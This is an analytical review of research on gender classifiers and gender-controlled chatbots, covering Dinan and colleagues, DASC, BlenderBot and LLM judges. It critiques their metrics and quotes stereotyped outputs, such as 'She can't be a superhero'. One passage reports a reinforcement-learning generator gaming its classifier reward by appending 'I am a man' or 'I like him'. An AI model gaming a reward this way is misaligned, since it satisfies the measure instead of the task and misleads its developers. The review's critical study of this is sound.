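The strongest evidence for statistical marking comes from the Wikipedia texts without gendered words and names. Dinan and colleagues trained a new classifier for each version of the texts, and the average accuracy stayed far above guessing. The results for each label are less tidy:

| Text | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
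| All words | 88.65% | 88.22% | 68.58% | 81.82% |
| Without gendered words | 86.94% | 74.62% | 74.33% | 78.63% |
| Without gendered words and names | 82.10% | 82.52% | 55.21% | 73.28% |

Removing the names improved accuracy on texts about women by eight points. This is probably because each newly trained classifier assigned doubtful texts to the three labels a little differently, since names can't have been misleading the classifier that badly. The average is therefore more reliable than any single column. It fell when the names were removed, mostly because of the neutral label.

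Even without pronouns, gendered nouns or names (bottom row), the classifier correctly labeled 82% of the texts about men and 83% of those about women. It assigned the opposite gender to at most 18% of either group, so the remaining words strongly indicate whether a Wikipedia biography is about a man or a woman.

The test does not show whether writers describe the same career differently for a man and a woman, or whether the men and women in Wikipedia had different careers. If most of the conductors are men, "orchestra" will predict a man even if every conductor is described the same way. Dinan and colleagues count both as bias because they define bias as any statistical difference of this kind. Separating the two would require comparing men and women in the same occupation.

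Another of their experiments suggests that careers matter a lot. They scored 65,000 biographies by the probability of "masculine" that the classifier gave a typical paragraph. The scores averaged 0.90 for men and 0.04 for women. Most of the ten highest-scoring people were conductors or other classical musicians. Five of the ten lowest-scoring people were actresses, but three were members of Congress and one was an aviator. But some paragraphs do look stereotyped. The most gendered paragraph about the film actress Linda Darnell says that she put her career on hold because of her husband.

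### Offensive messages

Dinan and colleagues ran the joint classifier on messages that people had labelled as safe or offensive, and dividing gender by role made a clear difference. The table shows how many of the messages with a masculine or feminine label were masculine.

| Role | Safe messages | Offensive messages |
|---|---|---|
| Person spoken about | 81.0% | 70.7% |
| Listener | 44.7% | 60.2% |
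| Speaker | 42.3% | 65.1% |

Compared with safe messages, the offensive ones looked more like messages from men to men, but were more often about women. A single masculinity score would have mixed these opposite effects. The team also examined the 20 most frequent words in messages that the classifier confidently labelled as about each gender. For women, 75% of these words were explicitly gendered, sexual or swear words, compared with 25% for men.

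The figures for speaker and listener should be treated with caution because nobody knew who had written the messages. The table would look the same if the classifier had only learned to associate swearing with men.

### Language models as judges

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use a general-purpose language model to classify the gender in a text, often along with a rule about words. This requires no labelled training data, and the researcher can describe the task in ordinary language. In *Man Made Language Models?* (2025), for instance, a program looked for masculine nouns used for people of any gender. Many of the nouns it found didn't always refer to people, so GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, checked each one in context.

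A judge can only be as good as the human answers used to check it, and people agree on some of these questions far more than on others. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. In *Man Made Language Models?*, two annotators reached 0.944 on whether a noun referred to a human. In *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025), workers judging whether a document was biased towards men, biased towards women or neutral reached only 0.575, even after the researchers discarded everyone who failed too many test questions.

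In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), four people read 100 stories and judged the characters' status, how stereotyped the story was, and who the main character was. Their agreement was about 0.7 (kappa). Two language models agreed with the majority on status in 82% and 86% of cases, but on the main character in only about 69%.

Explicitly gendered words may affect these judges' scores less than one would expect. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) replaced words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones, then had GPT-4o score the texts again on 19 features. The gender differences barely changed, with correlations of about 0.99 with the original results. Replacing GPT-4o with a Qwen model changed them more (correlations of 0.81 to 0.85). Even a high correlation between two judges doesn't show that either is right, because both may have learned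 the same stereotypes.

### A German test with two judges

Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used two methods to classify the gender of fictional people that eight language models had described in German. A program counted the gendered words in each text and assigned the more frequent gender. Mistral Nemo, an open model, also classified the text by gender. If the two results agreed, the text got that label, and otherwise it was labelled "unknown".

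Two of the researchers checked 240 texts by hand. The labels were right in 95% of all cases, but in only 77% of the cases labelled "unknown". In the rest of the "unknown" cases, the gender was recognizable or the label had some other problem. The category also combines people described without any gender and people on whom the judges disagreed, so it is a poor measure of how often a model writes neutrally.

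German adds a difficulty because masculine nouns for people can also refer to people of any gender. Gnadt and colleagues suspect that some texts about men are therefore labelled "unknown". If so, the measured share of men is too low, and the errors don't cancel out.

Most of the results are too large for this to matter much. When the prompt gave no hint of gender, Claude 3 Haiku described a woman in 93% of the classified texts, while Mistral Nemo described a man in 72%. Four of the eight models described women more often, and the other four described men more often. With stereotyped prompts, such as one about a person on a construction site, the gender matched the stereotype in 58% to 68% of cases, depending on the model.

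The wording of the prompts also influenced the fictional person's gender. German has two common words for a person of any gender, the grammatically feminine "die Person" and the grammatically masculine "der Mensch". The fictional person's gender matched the grammatical gender of the word in the prompt in 53% to 80% of cases. Gnadt and colleagues call for more testing of their method and suggest training a dedicated classifier for the task, which would return to the 2020 approach.

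### Four judges and a masculine skew

In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) examined whether the choice of judge changes the result. They asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually performs each of 22 roles, from engineer to grocery shopper. Eight language models answered the same question and also wrote scripts and other media about a person in each role, from prompts that didn't specify gender.

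The models' direct answers were close to the survey, but in the scripts many roles shifted to men. Across five general-purpose models, the masculine share rose from 44% in the direct answers to 66% in the scripts. For cooks, it rose from 16% to 79%.

The effect depended heavily on language. Across all eight models, the masculine share in the scripts was 84% in Hindi, 72% in Yoruba and 62% in Swahili, but about 50% in Hausa and 51% in English. Kazemi and colleagues count a script without a clear gender as half masculine and half feminine, so a share near 50% can mean equal numbers of men and women, many neutral scripts, or both.

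When told not to default to a male protagonist, seven of the eight models overshot towards women. GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.09, so its output no longer reflected which roles people associate with which gender. Asking the models to match real demographics avoided the overshoot but gave no reliable improvement.

Kazemi and colleagues tested the judges by having GPT-4o mini, two open models and a word rule score the direct answers on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). The last column gives the difference between direct answers and scripts on this scale.

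| Judge | Answers scored | Same direction as GPT-4o mini | Same score as GPT-4o mini | Shift towards men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | – | – | – | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.8% | 96.8% | 74.2% | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 95.0% | 97.2% | 67.5% | 0.42 |
| Word rule | 72.6% | 98.7% | 57.9% | 0.51 |

The scripts shift towards men with all four judges, and the effect is statistically significant with each, but its size varies. The shift is 42% smaller with Qwen than with GPT-4o mini, though Kazemi and colleagues call the reduction modest. The judges mostly differed on whether an answer meant "most often" or "almost always", that is, on how strongly gendered a role is.

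The comparison covered only the direct answers. GPT-4o mini alone identified the gender of the protagonists in the scripts, and two people checked 160 of these. In the 71 cases where both people named a specific gender, the model's answer matched theirs 97% of the time. It did worse at deciding whether a script had a gendered protagonist, and the two people often disagreed on that too.

These annotators read English translations. Swahili and Yoruba use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translation may have added a gender that the original lacked. In Hindi, where the skew was largest, the sample prompt uses a masculine verb form for the unspecified person. Judging by the German results, this could have made the models more likely to write about men. But it can't be the full explanation, because Yoruba has no grammatical gender and the shift there was almost as large.

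## A chatbot steered by the classifier's labels

In 2020, Dinan and colleagues used the joint classifier, instead of a list of gendered words, to label a chatbot's training data. With separate labels for each role, a developer might give a chatbot a feminine way of speaking without making it talk about women more often. The experiment had five steps:

1. The classifier labelled 250,000 messages from Reddit, a site that had supplied none of its training data.
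2. A program put the label in front of each message, for example "as: feminine" for a speaker classified as a woman.
3. The team trained three generators on these messages, one for each role, starting from a large model that already knew Reddit conversations.
4. For comparison, they trained another generator with labels from a gendered-word list. A message with more masculine than feminine words got the masculine label, and the reverse. A tie, or no gendered words at all, made it neutral.
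5. The generators replied to 1,000 messages from ConvAI2 with each masculine or feminine label, and a program counted the gendered words in the replies.

The last two columns of the table convert the reported percentages into numbers of words.

| Label | Gendered words | Masculine share | Masculine words | Feminine words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About: feminine | 1,151 | 19.72% | 227 | 924 |
| To: feminine | 246 | 48.0% | 118 | 128 |
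| As: feminine | 227 | 51.0% | 116 | 111 |
| Word list: feminine | 1,158 | 18.22% | 211 | 947 |
| About: masculine | 800 | 91.62% | 733 | 67 |
| To: masculine | 372 | 75.0% | 279 | 93 |
| As: masculine | 402 | 71.6% | 288 | 114 |
| Word list: masculine | 1,459 | 94.8% | 1,383 | 76 |

### What the counts can measure

The "about" labels had a strong effect. With the feminine label, the generator used almost as many feminine words as the word-list version did. With the masculine label, it used only about half as many masculine words as that version, perhaps because the classifier also applies the masculine label to messages that contain no masculine words, such as messages about sport.

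The "as" labels look much weaker. Changing the speaker from a man to a woman cut the number of masculine words from 288 to 116, but the number of feminine words barely changed (114 and 111). The feminine label therefore didn't make the chatbot use more feminine words than the masculine label did, which the percentages don't show.

The even split doesn't mean that the label failed, because a woman talking about her husband uses masculine words, and most first-person sentences need no gendered word. With "as: feminine", 1,000 replies contained only 227 gendered words, so at least 77% of the replies had none. Dinan and colleagues attribute the even split to the classifier's training data. In ConvAI2, fewer than half of the gendered words used by female speakers are feminine, and in the film dialogue only a third are. The researchers compare this with the Bechdel test, which a film passes if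 it has two women who talk to each other about something other than a man.

Counting gendered words is the wrong test for "as" and "to". It also favours the word-list generator, which learned from labels based on the same kind of count. Dinan and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and conclude that word lists are insufficient for both control and evaluation. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the table can't show that the classifier's labels are better. Showing that would have required people to guess the speaker's gender from the replies, as they did in the 2019 study.

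The experiment also provides little evidence about how to make text less gendered. Dinan and colleagues report no results for a neutral label or for a generator without labels. Without such a baseline, readers can't tell whether "as: feminine" removed masculine words, "as: masculine" added them, or both.

The labels don't show degree either. A message that the classifier scores as 51% likely to be masculine gets the same label as one at 99%, so a user can't ask for a slightly masculine reply.

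### The sample replies

Dinan and colleagues support their case for the classifier with sample replies. When asked to speak as a woman, the chatbot wrote "Awwww, that sounds wonderful", and when asked to speak as a man, it wrote "You can do it bro!" A reader would notice the difference even if neither reply contained a word from a list of gendered words.

But the two replies answered different messages. The feminine one responded to a message saying "Awww! Cute!" about four dachshunds, and the masculine one to a self-described "grease monkey" (a mechanic) trying to stay busy. The chatbot may have been matching the tone of the messages as much as the label. Dinan and colleagues don't show replies to the same message under both labels. The other four sample replies with an "as" label have no obvious sign of gender, including a "masculine" one that just thanks people for their help.

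The "about" labels distorted replies in a different way, by adding people to conversations that had not mentioned them. When someone said "I love working out", the chatbot with the masculine label answered, "I'm really glad he does". The feminine label also produced openly sexist replies. Asked about vegans and superheroes, the chatbot answered, "She's a girl. She can't be a superhero", and it responded to advice about making friends by saying that being a girl leaves few opportunities for it. The superhero reply would score very well on the word count because it has three feminine words and no masculine ones.

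The "to" labels also raise a practical problem, because someone has to know or guess the user's gender before choosing one. *Listener's Social Identity Matters in Personalised Response Generation* (2020) describes gender classifiers and chatbots built to study how people adapt to a listener. The paper includes a promise not to use them in real applications, because gender is hard to detect and misgendering harms people.

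### How a classifier passes on stereotypes

A generator can learn a stereotype from labels even if the difference between men and women is small. For example, if "aww" appears in 20 of 1,000 messages by women and 10 of 1,000 by men, the word is a weak clue to gender, since men wrote a third of the messages containing it. But the classifier must assign one label to each message, and if nothing else points to a gender, "feminine" is the better guess for all 30.

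In the labelled data, "aww" now appears only after the feminine label. A generator trained on this data learns to use it sometimes with that label and never with the masculine one. The classifier has turned a two-to-one difference into an absolute one, even though it made the best possible guess each time. Training on its probabilities instead of its labels would preserve more of the original proportions.

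The classifier's training data made this worse. Only the Yelp reviews came from people speaking as themselves, and the labels on those reviews were an older classifier's high-confidence predictions, which presumably favoured the most typical examples. The other speakers were film characters or personas played by online workers. So the classifier mostly learned how people portray men and women. On everyday conversation, its accuracy at identifying the speaker's gender was only slightly better than chance.

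### Labels based on what a man would never say

In *Stylistic Dialogue Generation via Information-Guided Reinforcement Learning Strategy*, Su, Cai and colleagues (2020) built a Chinese dataset with labels defined partly by stereotypes. They wanted chatbots with a recognizably male or female style, which they say improves user satisfaction. They collected 200,000 replies from Douban, a Chinese social network, half from women and half from men.

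However, the labels came from the judgments of six annotators, not from the writers' gender. The annotators' only guideline was to mark a reply as female if they thought a man was very unlikely to say it, and as male if they thought a woman was very unlikely to say it. At least five of them agreed on a male label for 5,184 replies and on a female label for 10,710, which is about 8% of the total.

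Su and colleagues trained a classifier on these replies plus 15,000 neutral ones. It predicted the annotators' opinions with 91.7% accuracy. They then used it to label 4.58 million other replies, of which it classified 94% as neutral, 4.5% as female and 1.5% as male. A generator therefore learns the male style from the small fraction of replies that best fit what the annotators considered male.

The team also tested reinforcement learning, which trains a generator to favor replies that the classifier scores highly. The generator learned to raise its score by ending its replies with "I like him" for the female style and "I am a man" for the male style. Human judges rated the male style at 4.58 on a five-point scale where 3 means no obvious style, but the quality of the male replies was only 2.31, compared with 3.13 for an ordinary generator.

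To prevent this, Su and colleagues kept the neutral words of a human reply fixed during training and let the generator replace only the words most strongly associated with a gender. "My husband and his friends" could become "My wife and her friends" for a male speaker. Quality rose to 3.02, while the style score stayed fairly high at 4.03. The method made the replies more relevant, but the reward still came from the same classifier and reflected the same narrow idea of gender, in which a man who mentions his husband would count as speaking like a woman.

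The stereotypes are plain in a companion paper, *Prototype-to-Style* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2020), in which a generator adapts existing replies to a requested style. One original reply was about people wanting higher salaries. In the male version, the speaker tells his "buddy" to hurry up and pay him more. In the female version, she hopes "our boyfriends" get a raise. Another reply was about having nightmares, which the female version blamed on menstruation. Su and colleagues present both examples as successes, which they are by the standard of the paper's labels.

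### DASC and the soldier

*Semantic Space Grounded Weighted Decoding for Multi-Attribute Controllable Dialogue Generation* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2023) presents DASC, a chatbot that controls several properties of a reply at once. The user can choose a gender style (male, female or neutral), one of eight emotion labels, and whether the reply should be a question. For the gender labels, Zhang, Wu and Zhu trained a new classifier on Su and colleagues' annotated replies and used it to label DuLemon, a collection of Chinese conversations with about 353,000 training messages.

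DASC combines training on labelled data with classifier-guided decoding. At each step, it raises the probability of tokens that suit the requested properties:

1. Every token has a list of numbers that describes which properties it tends to express.
2. The program converts the generator's current internal state into a similar list for each requested property, such as "male" and "fear", and averages them.
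3. The dot product of this average and a token's list shows how well the token fits. A good fit raises the token's score.

The lists and the generator learn together, so this method requires retraining, unlike a separate classifier added at generation time. Its advantage is that tokens with similar lists get similar scores. If "nice" suits a happy reply, "glad" also gets a higher score, even if the training data had no example of it in that position.

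Zhang and colleagues compared DASC with four alternatives. One used the classifiers to pick the best of five drafts. Another used control tokens. A third, Director, is an older form of classifier-guided decoding that learns separate numbers for every combination of token and property. The table gives the accuracy of the gender style as judged by the classifier and by two volunteers, who evaluated 100 conversations. The volunteers also rated how sensible the replies were on a scale from 1 to 4.

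| Method | Gender accuracy, classifier | Gender accuracy, people | Sensible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 68.49% | 80% | 3.46 |
| Best of five drafts | 75.46% | 81% | 3.44 |
| Control tokens | 85.32% | 85% | 3.46 |
| Director | 95.81% | 87% | 3.26 |
| DASC | 95.85% | 88% | 3.28 |

DASC improved accuracy over no control by 27 points when the classifier judged the replies, but by eight points when the volunteers did. The volunteers also found the replies slightly less sensible. The classifier had also labelled the training data, so a generator could get a high score by learning the classifier's mistakes. The volunteers saw a smaller sample with a different mix of emotions, which may explain part of the gap.

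When asked for a male style, the chatbots sometimes made the speaker a soldier, and when asked for a female style, someone who looks after babies. The volunteers also counted these as mistakes because anyone can do either job, but a classifier trained on the annotators' expectations would be more likely to label them as successes.

DASC's treatment of similar words may even help stereotypes spread. Zhang and colleagues show that the lists for "handsome" and "male" end up close together, and cite this as a reason the control works. If "soldier" also ends up near "male", a request for a male style will favour the word "soldier" in the same way, but they did not test this.

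Their explanation for the stereotypes is that the classifier's training labels were already biased, and that the automatic labels passed the bias on to the generator. They propose three remedies without testing any:

- *Cleaning the labels.* This would address the cause. But the annotators had labelled replies by what a man or woman would be unlikely to say, so a strict cleaning might leave little except statements such as "I am a man".
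- *Penalizing biased tokens during generation.* Someone would need a list of them, and a penalty on "soldier" would also affect users who want to talk about the army.
- *Training on human ratings of the replies.* This depends on the raters. The two volunteers noticed the soldier, but Su and colleagues' annotators might have approved of him.

Another limitation of the high accuracy is that the requested gender came from the true human reply, as in the 2019 study, so it often suited the conversation already. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test, requesting all eight emotions for the same conversation, and DASC's accuracy on emotion fell from 86% to 65%. They left the gender unchanged because the conversation sometimes determines it. The study therefore doesn't show how well DASC can give the same speaker a different gender.

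They also tried simply asking GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to reply in a male or female voice. The classifier detected the requested gender in 69.49% of its replies, barely more than with no control. Either the instruction had little effect, or the model expressed gender in ways the classifier didn't recognize.

### How people perceive a prompted gender

Developers can now ask a chatbot for a style in plain language, without labels or retraining. Stereotypes are still a problem, because the model has already learned associations with "male" and "female" from its training text. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), a male persona raised the bias score of the stories compared with a neutral persona, and a female persona lowered it by a smaller amount. Several personality traits had a stronger effect than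 gender.

Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, tested how people perceive chatbots prompted to sound masculine or feminine. In October 2026, 1,060 adults in the United States each had five three-minute text chats with one of three models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. They knew they were talking to an AI. For each chat, the prompt set a random level of gender from 0 ("very masculine") to 6 ("very feminine"), meant to shape the tone and wording. The topic was sports, relationships or commuting, or was left open. Participants then rated the chatbot on the same scale and explained their choice. This gave 5,264 usable chats.

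| Level in the prompt | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0, very masculine | 1.76 | 2 |
| 1, moderately masculine | 1.98 | 2 |
| 2, slightly masculine | 2.27 | 2 |
| 3, neither masculine nor feminine | 2.73 | 3 |
| 4, slightly feminine | 3.52 | 3 |
| 5, moderately feminine | 3.88 | 4 |
| 6, very feminine | 4.27 | 5 |

The average rating moved in the requested direction at every step, so a short prompt provides a kind of scale that the 2020 labels lacked. But the scale is coarse, since the levels in the prompt span six points and the average ratings span only 2.5. The median rating was "slightly masculine" for all three masculine levels.

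Part of this compression comes from the rating scale. Nobody can rate a chatbot below 0, so any disagreement about a "very masculine" one raises the average. Some participants also said they were reluctant to judge by stereotypes. Fadaei and colleagues point out that the level in the prompt isn't a correct answer to measure the ratings against.

With the "neither" prompt, the average rating was slightly masculine (2.73, where 3 is neutral). Fadaei and colleagues connect this with the idea that people treat masculinity as the unmarked norm. But the lean is modest, since the median was exactly neutral. Compared with this prompt, asking for "slightly feminine" changed the average by 0.79 points, while asking for "slightly masculine" changed it by only 0.46.

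The cues resemble those from 2020. Chatbots with a feminine prompt wrote longer messages with "aww", "oooh" and "sweetie", while those with a masculine prompt were short and direct. One participant called a masculine chatbot a "gym bro". Some people found the feminine style warm and others found it infantilizing, while some found the masculine style logical and others found it rude. These are selected examples, and Fadaei and colleagues did not count how often each cue occurred.

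The study's design made such cues almost unavoidable. The prompt asked for "masculine-coded" or "feminine-coded" language but told the chatbot not to reveal a gender, so it could hardly mark gender explicitly. It had to rely on statistical marking and exaggerate it to make it noticeable within three minutes. The study shows which conventions models and people share, but a chatbot allowed to mention being someone's sister might need fewer of them.

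The same words could also give different impressions. Under masculine prompts, participants rated chats about sports as the most masculine and chats about relationships as the least masculine. One person rated a "very feminine" chatbot as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts, like "my husband or brother". Another treated football as a masculine cue but said she had watched a game the day before.

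Women rated the chatbots as somewhat more masculine than men did at the middle levels, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.047 for the "neither" prompt). Only 19 participants described themselves as non-binary, genderfluid or agender, too few to compare separately. One non-binary participant rated a "neither" chatbot as slightly feminine and compared it to a "straight sixth grade soccer mom".

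## BlenderBot and first names: a lower classifier score with larger differences in wording

Smith and Williams wanted a chatbot that talks to someone called Martha in the same way as to someone called John. In their 2021 study they retrained BlenderBot in several ways, one of which used labels from Dinan and colleagues' gender classifier as control tokens. According to the same classifier, the labels helped a little. But in a separate count of words, conversations opened with women's names and those opened with men's names differed about twice as much as before.

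### Two copies of one chatbot

To get enough conversations, Smith and Williams had two copies of BlenderBot talk to each other, mostly using the version with 2.7 billion parameters. Each copy received a random persona. One copy always opened with "Hi! My name is" and one of 383 first names, each of which is more common among either women or men in the United States. Each conversation ended after 12 messages, and the team generated about 920,000 conversations for each model.

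The program chose the personas at random, independently of the name, so any consistent difference between the two groups of conversations must come from the name.

The wording differed in many ways. Jobs held mostly by women, such as receptionist, came up more often after a woman's name, and jobs like plumber after a man's. Across occupations, this skew had a correlation of 0.58 with the gender balance of the American workforce. Some reactions had no obvious connection with gender. For example, when the speaker was called Martha, the other copy tended to reply "WHY DID YOU SAY THAT NAME", a line from a Batman film.

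### Two ways to measure the difference

For the main measure, the classifier labels every message after the introduction as masculine or feminine. It labels the speaker's gender in messages from the copy with the name, and the gender of the person spoken to in messages from the partner. The correct label is always the gender of the name, and classifier bias is the accuracy minus the 50% expected by chance.

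The original BlenderBot scored 1.40 points, meaning that the classifier was right 51.4% of the time. This score is about a third of the one for small talk between people, on which the classifier was only four or five points better than guessing.

The score also varied as would be expected if the effect were real. It was 0.15 points for names only loosely tied to one gender and 1.53 for names whose American bearers are over 99% one gender. It was also higher near the start of the conversation, when the name had appeared recently. Smaller versions of BlenderBot scored lower, though not in order of size (0.20 points with 400 million parameters and 0.57 with 90 million).

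The other measure compares the words directly:

1. A program sorts all tokens by how much more often they appear after women's names than after men's.
2. It divides the sorted list into six groups, each making up about a sixth of the text.
3. For each group, it calculates the relative difference d in frequency between the two kinds of conversation.
4. It combines the six differences into one number:

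word-use difference = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆²)

In the original BlenderBot, women's names raised the frequency of the most feminine group by 5.9%, and men's names raised that of the most masculine group by 7.6%. These two groups account for almost all of the total of 0.098.

This measure needs neither a classifier nor a list of gendered words, but it doesn't separate stereotypes from trivial differences. The most unbalanced words were "danielle" and "josh", presumably because the partner repeated the name. The measure also doesn't capture the direction of a difference, so a chatbot that discussed poker with women and fashion with men would show as large a word-use difference as one that did the opposite.

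### Labels, scrambled names and penalties

Smith and Williams retrained every model on conversations that BlenderBot had generated. They retrained one without any remedy, and it is the proper baseline. A comparison with the original BlenderBot would mix the effect of the remedy with the effects of retraining and of a simpler method of generating replies. The original compared ten candidate replies at a time and had to write at least 20 tokens, while the retrained models took the most likely token at each step.

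They tested four remedies, two of them based on control tokens:

- *Classifier labels.* If the classifier gave a line of the conversation more than 55% for either gender, the program attached a label with the speaker and the gender. All other lines got the label "neutral". When the finished model wrote, the label was always "neutral".
- *Word-frequency labels.* For each token, the program divided its frequency in conversations with names of the same gender by its frequency in all conversations. A token that appears 11 times per 10,000 after women's names and 10 times overall has a ratio of 1.1. Lines with an average ratio above 1.008 got the label "bias" and the rest got "no_bias", which was also the setting for the finished model.
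- *Name scrambling.* The program replaced the name in the introduction with a random one, so a conversation about fashion might now begin with Josh. The model can then learn nothing about the conversation from the name.
- *Unlikelihood training.* Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the data. Here the model also receives a penalty for tokens that are overused with names of the gender in question, in proportion to the overuse. In the token-level version, the penalty applies to words in the training conversations. In the sequence-level version, the model writes its own continuation and the penalty applies to the words it chose.

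### A better score and a larger difference

The last column of the table comes from a further test, in which the speaker gave an openly gendered description, such as "Hi! I am an elderly woman," instead of a name.

| Training | Classifier bias | Word-use difference | Classifier bias, gendered description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 1.40 | 0.098 | 2.92 |
| Retraining alone | 1.10 | 0.103 | 2.47 |
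| Classifier labels | 0.89 | 0.215 | 2.85 |
| Word-frequency labels | 0.12 | 0.150 | 1.75 |
| Name scrambling | 0.15 | 0.035 | 2.32 |
| Unlikelihood, token-level | 1.10 | 0.108 | 1.99 |
| Unlikelihood, sequence-level | 0.34 | 0.074 | 1.26 |

Smith and Williams write that all three types of method reduced the bias dramatically. This is true of name scrambling, which did well on both measures, but not of the classifier labels. More than half of the labels' improvement over the original came from retraining alone, and the labels themselves contributed only 0.21 points. That contribution came entirely from the partner's messages, where classifier bias fell from 1.28 to 0.86 points. For the speaker with the name, it was 0.92 points with the labels and 0.89 without.

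Meanwhile, the difference in word use more than doubled. The most feminine words were 6.0% more common with women's names after retraining alone, and 14.2% more common with the classifier labels.

With gendered descriptions, the labels removed most of the benefit of retraining, since 2.85 is closer to the original 2.92 than to 2.47. Name scrambling also barely helped, presumably because it only teaches a model to ignore names. A low score is less clearly desirable here, because someone who has just mentioned being a woman may reasonably expect a reply that takes that into account.

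The word-frequency labels have the lowest classifier bias in the table, but this average understates their bias because it combines 0.50 for the speaker with the name and −0.20 for the partner, which partly cancel. A negative score means the classifier was wrong more often than right, so the partner's messages leaned slightly towards the opposite gender. Name scrambling scored 0.17 and 0.13, which are both positive and so don't cancel.

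The classifier labels had hardly any effect on the results for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a similar collection of sentence pairs. Compared with retraining alone, they changed the model's preference on a net one or two of 497 pairs in StereoSet and three of 262 in CrowS-Pairs. The share of offensive messages rose from 0.19% to 0.29% but stayed very low.

### The version that people liked

Smith and Williams recommend controlled generation for reducing bias without a loss of quality, because people rated it best. The only controlled version that raters saw used word frequencies, so their ratings don't show how people would judge the version that used classifier labels. Raters preferred the word-frequency version's named speaker to the original BlenderBot's 56% of the time (p < 0.01) and found its partner more human 55% of the time (p < 0.05). Sequence-level unlikelihood training made the named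 speaker seem less human, and only 44% chose it.

### Why the wording diverged

Smith and Williams suggest that labels are an indirect remedy. Name scrambling breaks the link between a name and the words that follow it, whereas labels leave the name as informative as before and require the model to learn what distinguishes a neutral line from a gendered one. This probably explains why the labels helped so little, but not why the word-use difference rose from 0.103 to 0.215.

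The same objection applies to the explanation that the classifier's labels were too weak. They were weak, given the classifier's accuracy on small talk, and a 55% threshold lets through many labels that are little better than guesses. But a model trained with random labels would learn to ignore them, so the result should again resemble retraining alone. The word-frequency labels, which did not depend on the classifier, also increased the difference.

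The model may also have learned to lower its score on the classifier that labelled its training data, a concern that applies to DASC too. It could have avoided whatever the classifier detects while still treating names differently in other ways, which would fit the lower score and more divergent wording. But if so, it did this badly. The word-frequency labels lowered classifier bias far more without using the classifier, and the classifier labels' advantage over retraining disappeared when the speaker gave a description instead of a name.

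For the word-frequency labels, the larger differences in wording may come from how the labels are calculated, a possibility Smith and Williams don't discuss. A line from a conversation with a woman's name gets "no_bias" if its words are balanced or typical of men's names. A model that always writes with "no_bias" therefore avoids words that fit the name and keeps those that fit the opposite gender. Its wording may shift too far toward the opposite gender, which would explain the partner's negative score. Because the word-use difference has no direction, overshooting in this way increases it.

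This can't explain the result with the classifier labels, because "neutral" excludes lines that lean strongly either way. Perhaps a constant label limits the model to fewer stock replies. If the model then always picks the most likely token, a slight preference for one reply with Martha and another with John would produce those different replies every time. A test on a longer list of names, chosen to vary by both race and gender, gives this idea some support. There, retraining without any labels raised the word-use difference from 0.145 to 0.254, so the measure can rise for reasons unrelated to gender labels. Smith and Williams don't report the number of distinct replies from each model, which would test this idea, or results from several training runs per method, which would show how much the figures vary by chance.

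*I'm sorry to hear that*, a 2022 follow-up led by Smith, found a similar problem with a different classifier. It measured how the tone of BlenderBot 2.0's replies changed when people mentioned belonging to any of about 600 groups, such as disabled people. The classifier labelled replies by how strongly they followed the typical tone for that group, and the retrained chatbot generated its replies with the low-bias label. The overall difference in tone fell by 24%, mostly because the chatbot offered less sympathy to some groups, but the differences in envy and hate grew by 10% and 38%. The chatbot also repeated the user's sentence more often, which would fit the idea that its replies became narrower.

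### Testing with a fresh classifier

Training a new classifier on the changed model's output is a stricter test than reusing the classifier from training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed how much this can matter in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network to detect whether a tweet mentions another user and used adversarial training, as Liu and colleagues later did, to remove the tweet author's gender from the network's internal activity. The opposing classifier's accuracy fell to about 50%.

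Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data, and it recovered the gender 58.5% of the time, compared with 60.1% without any attempt at removal. Almost all of the information remained, although the original opponent's failure had suggested that it was gone.

Smith and Williams did not train a new classifier to tell women's names from men's in the retrained chatbot's conversations. The task would probably have been easier than before, since the words themselves differed more.

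A classifier's errors can also change with the model being evaluated. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that people considered far fewer of the high-scoring texts toxic than the classifier's scores suggested, and the gap grew with the strength of the intervention. The scores therefore overstated the treated model's toxicity. Scores that were reasonably accurate before a model was retrained may be too high or too low afterwards.

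*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing one bias can strengthen another. The researchers trained a small Llama model to score highly with a reward model, a program that rates answers, and added a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter as intended, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Among 30 published attempts to remove such biases, the researchers found none that reported enough evidence to rule out such a side effect. They recommend measuring several properties of the text the changed model writes, as Smith and Williams did with the word counts. The comparison is otherwise loose, because BlenderBot was trained to imitate labelled conversations rather than to maximize a reward.

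Two measures of bias can diverge much more than they did for BlenderBot. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training. Explicit racial bias fell from 49.6% to 8.13%, but in a word-association test, where 50% would be unbiased, the share of negative words the model assigned to "black" rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

### Hidden gender in word embeddings

The best-known argument that a better score may only hide bias is about word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Earlier researchers had measured a word's gender bias by comparing it with the difference between "he" and "she":

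bias of w = w · (he − she)

The standard remedy removes this part from every word that should be neutral. If g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the new list for a word w is

w′ = w − (w · g) g

The new list has no component along g, so its measured bias is zero. But the similarity between two treated words v and w is

v′ · w′ = v · w − (v · g)(w · g)

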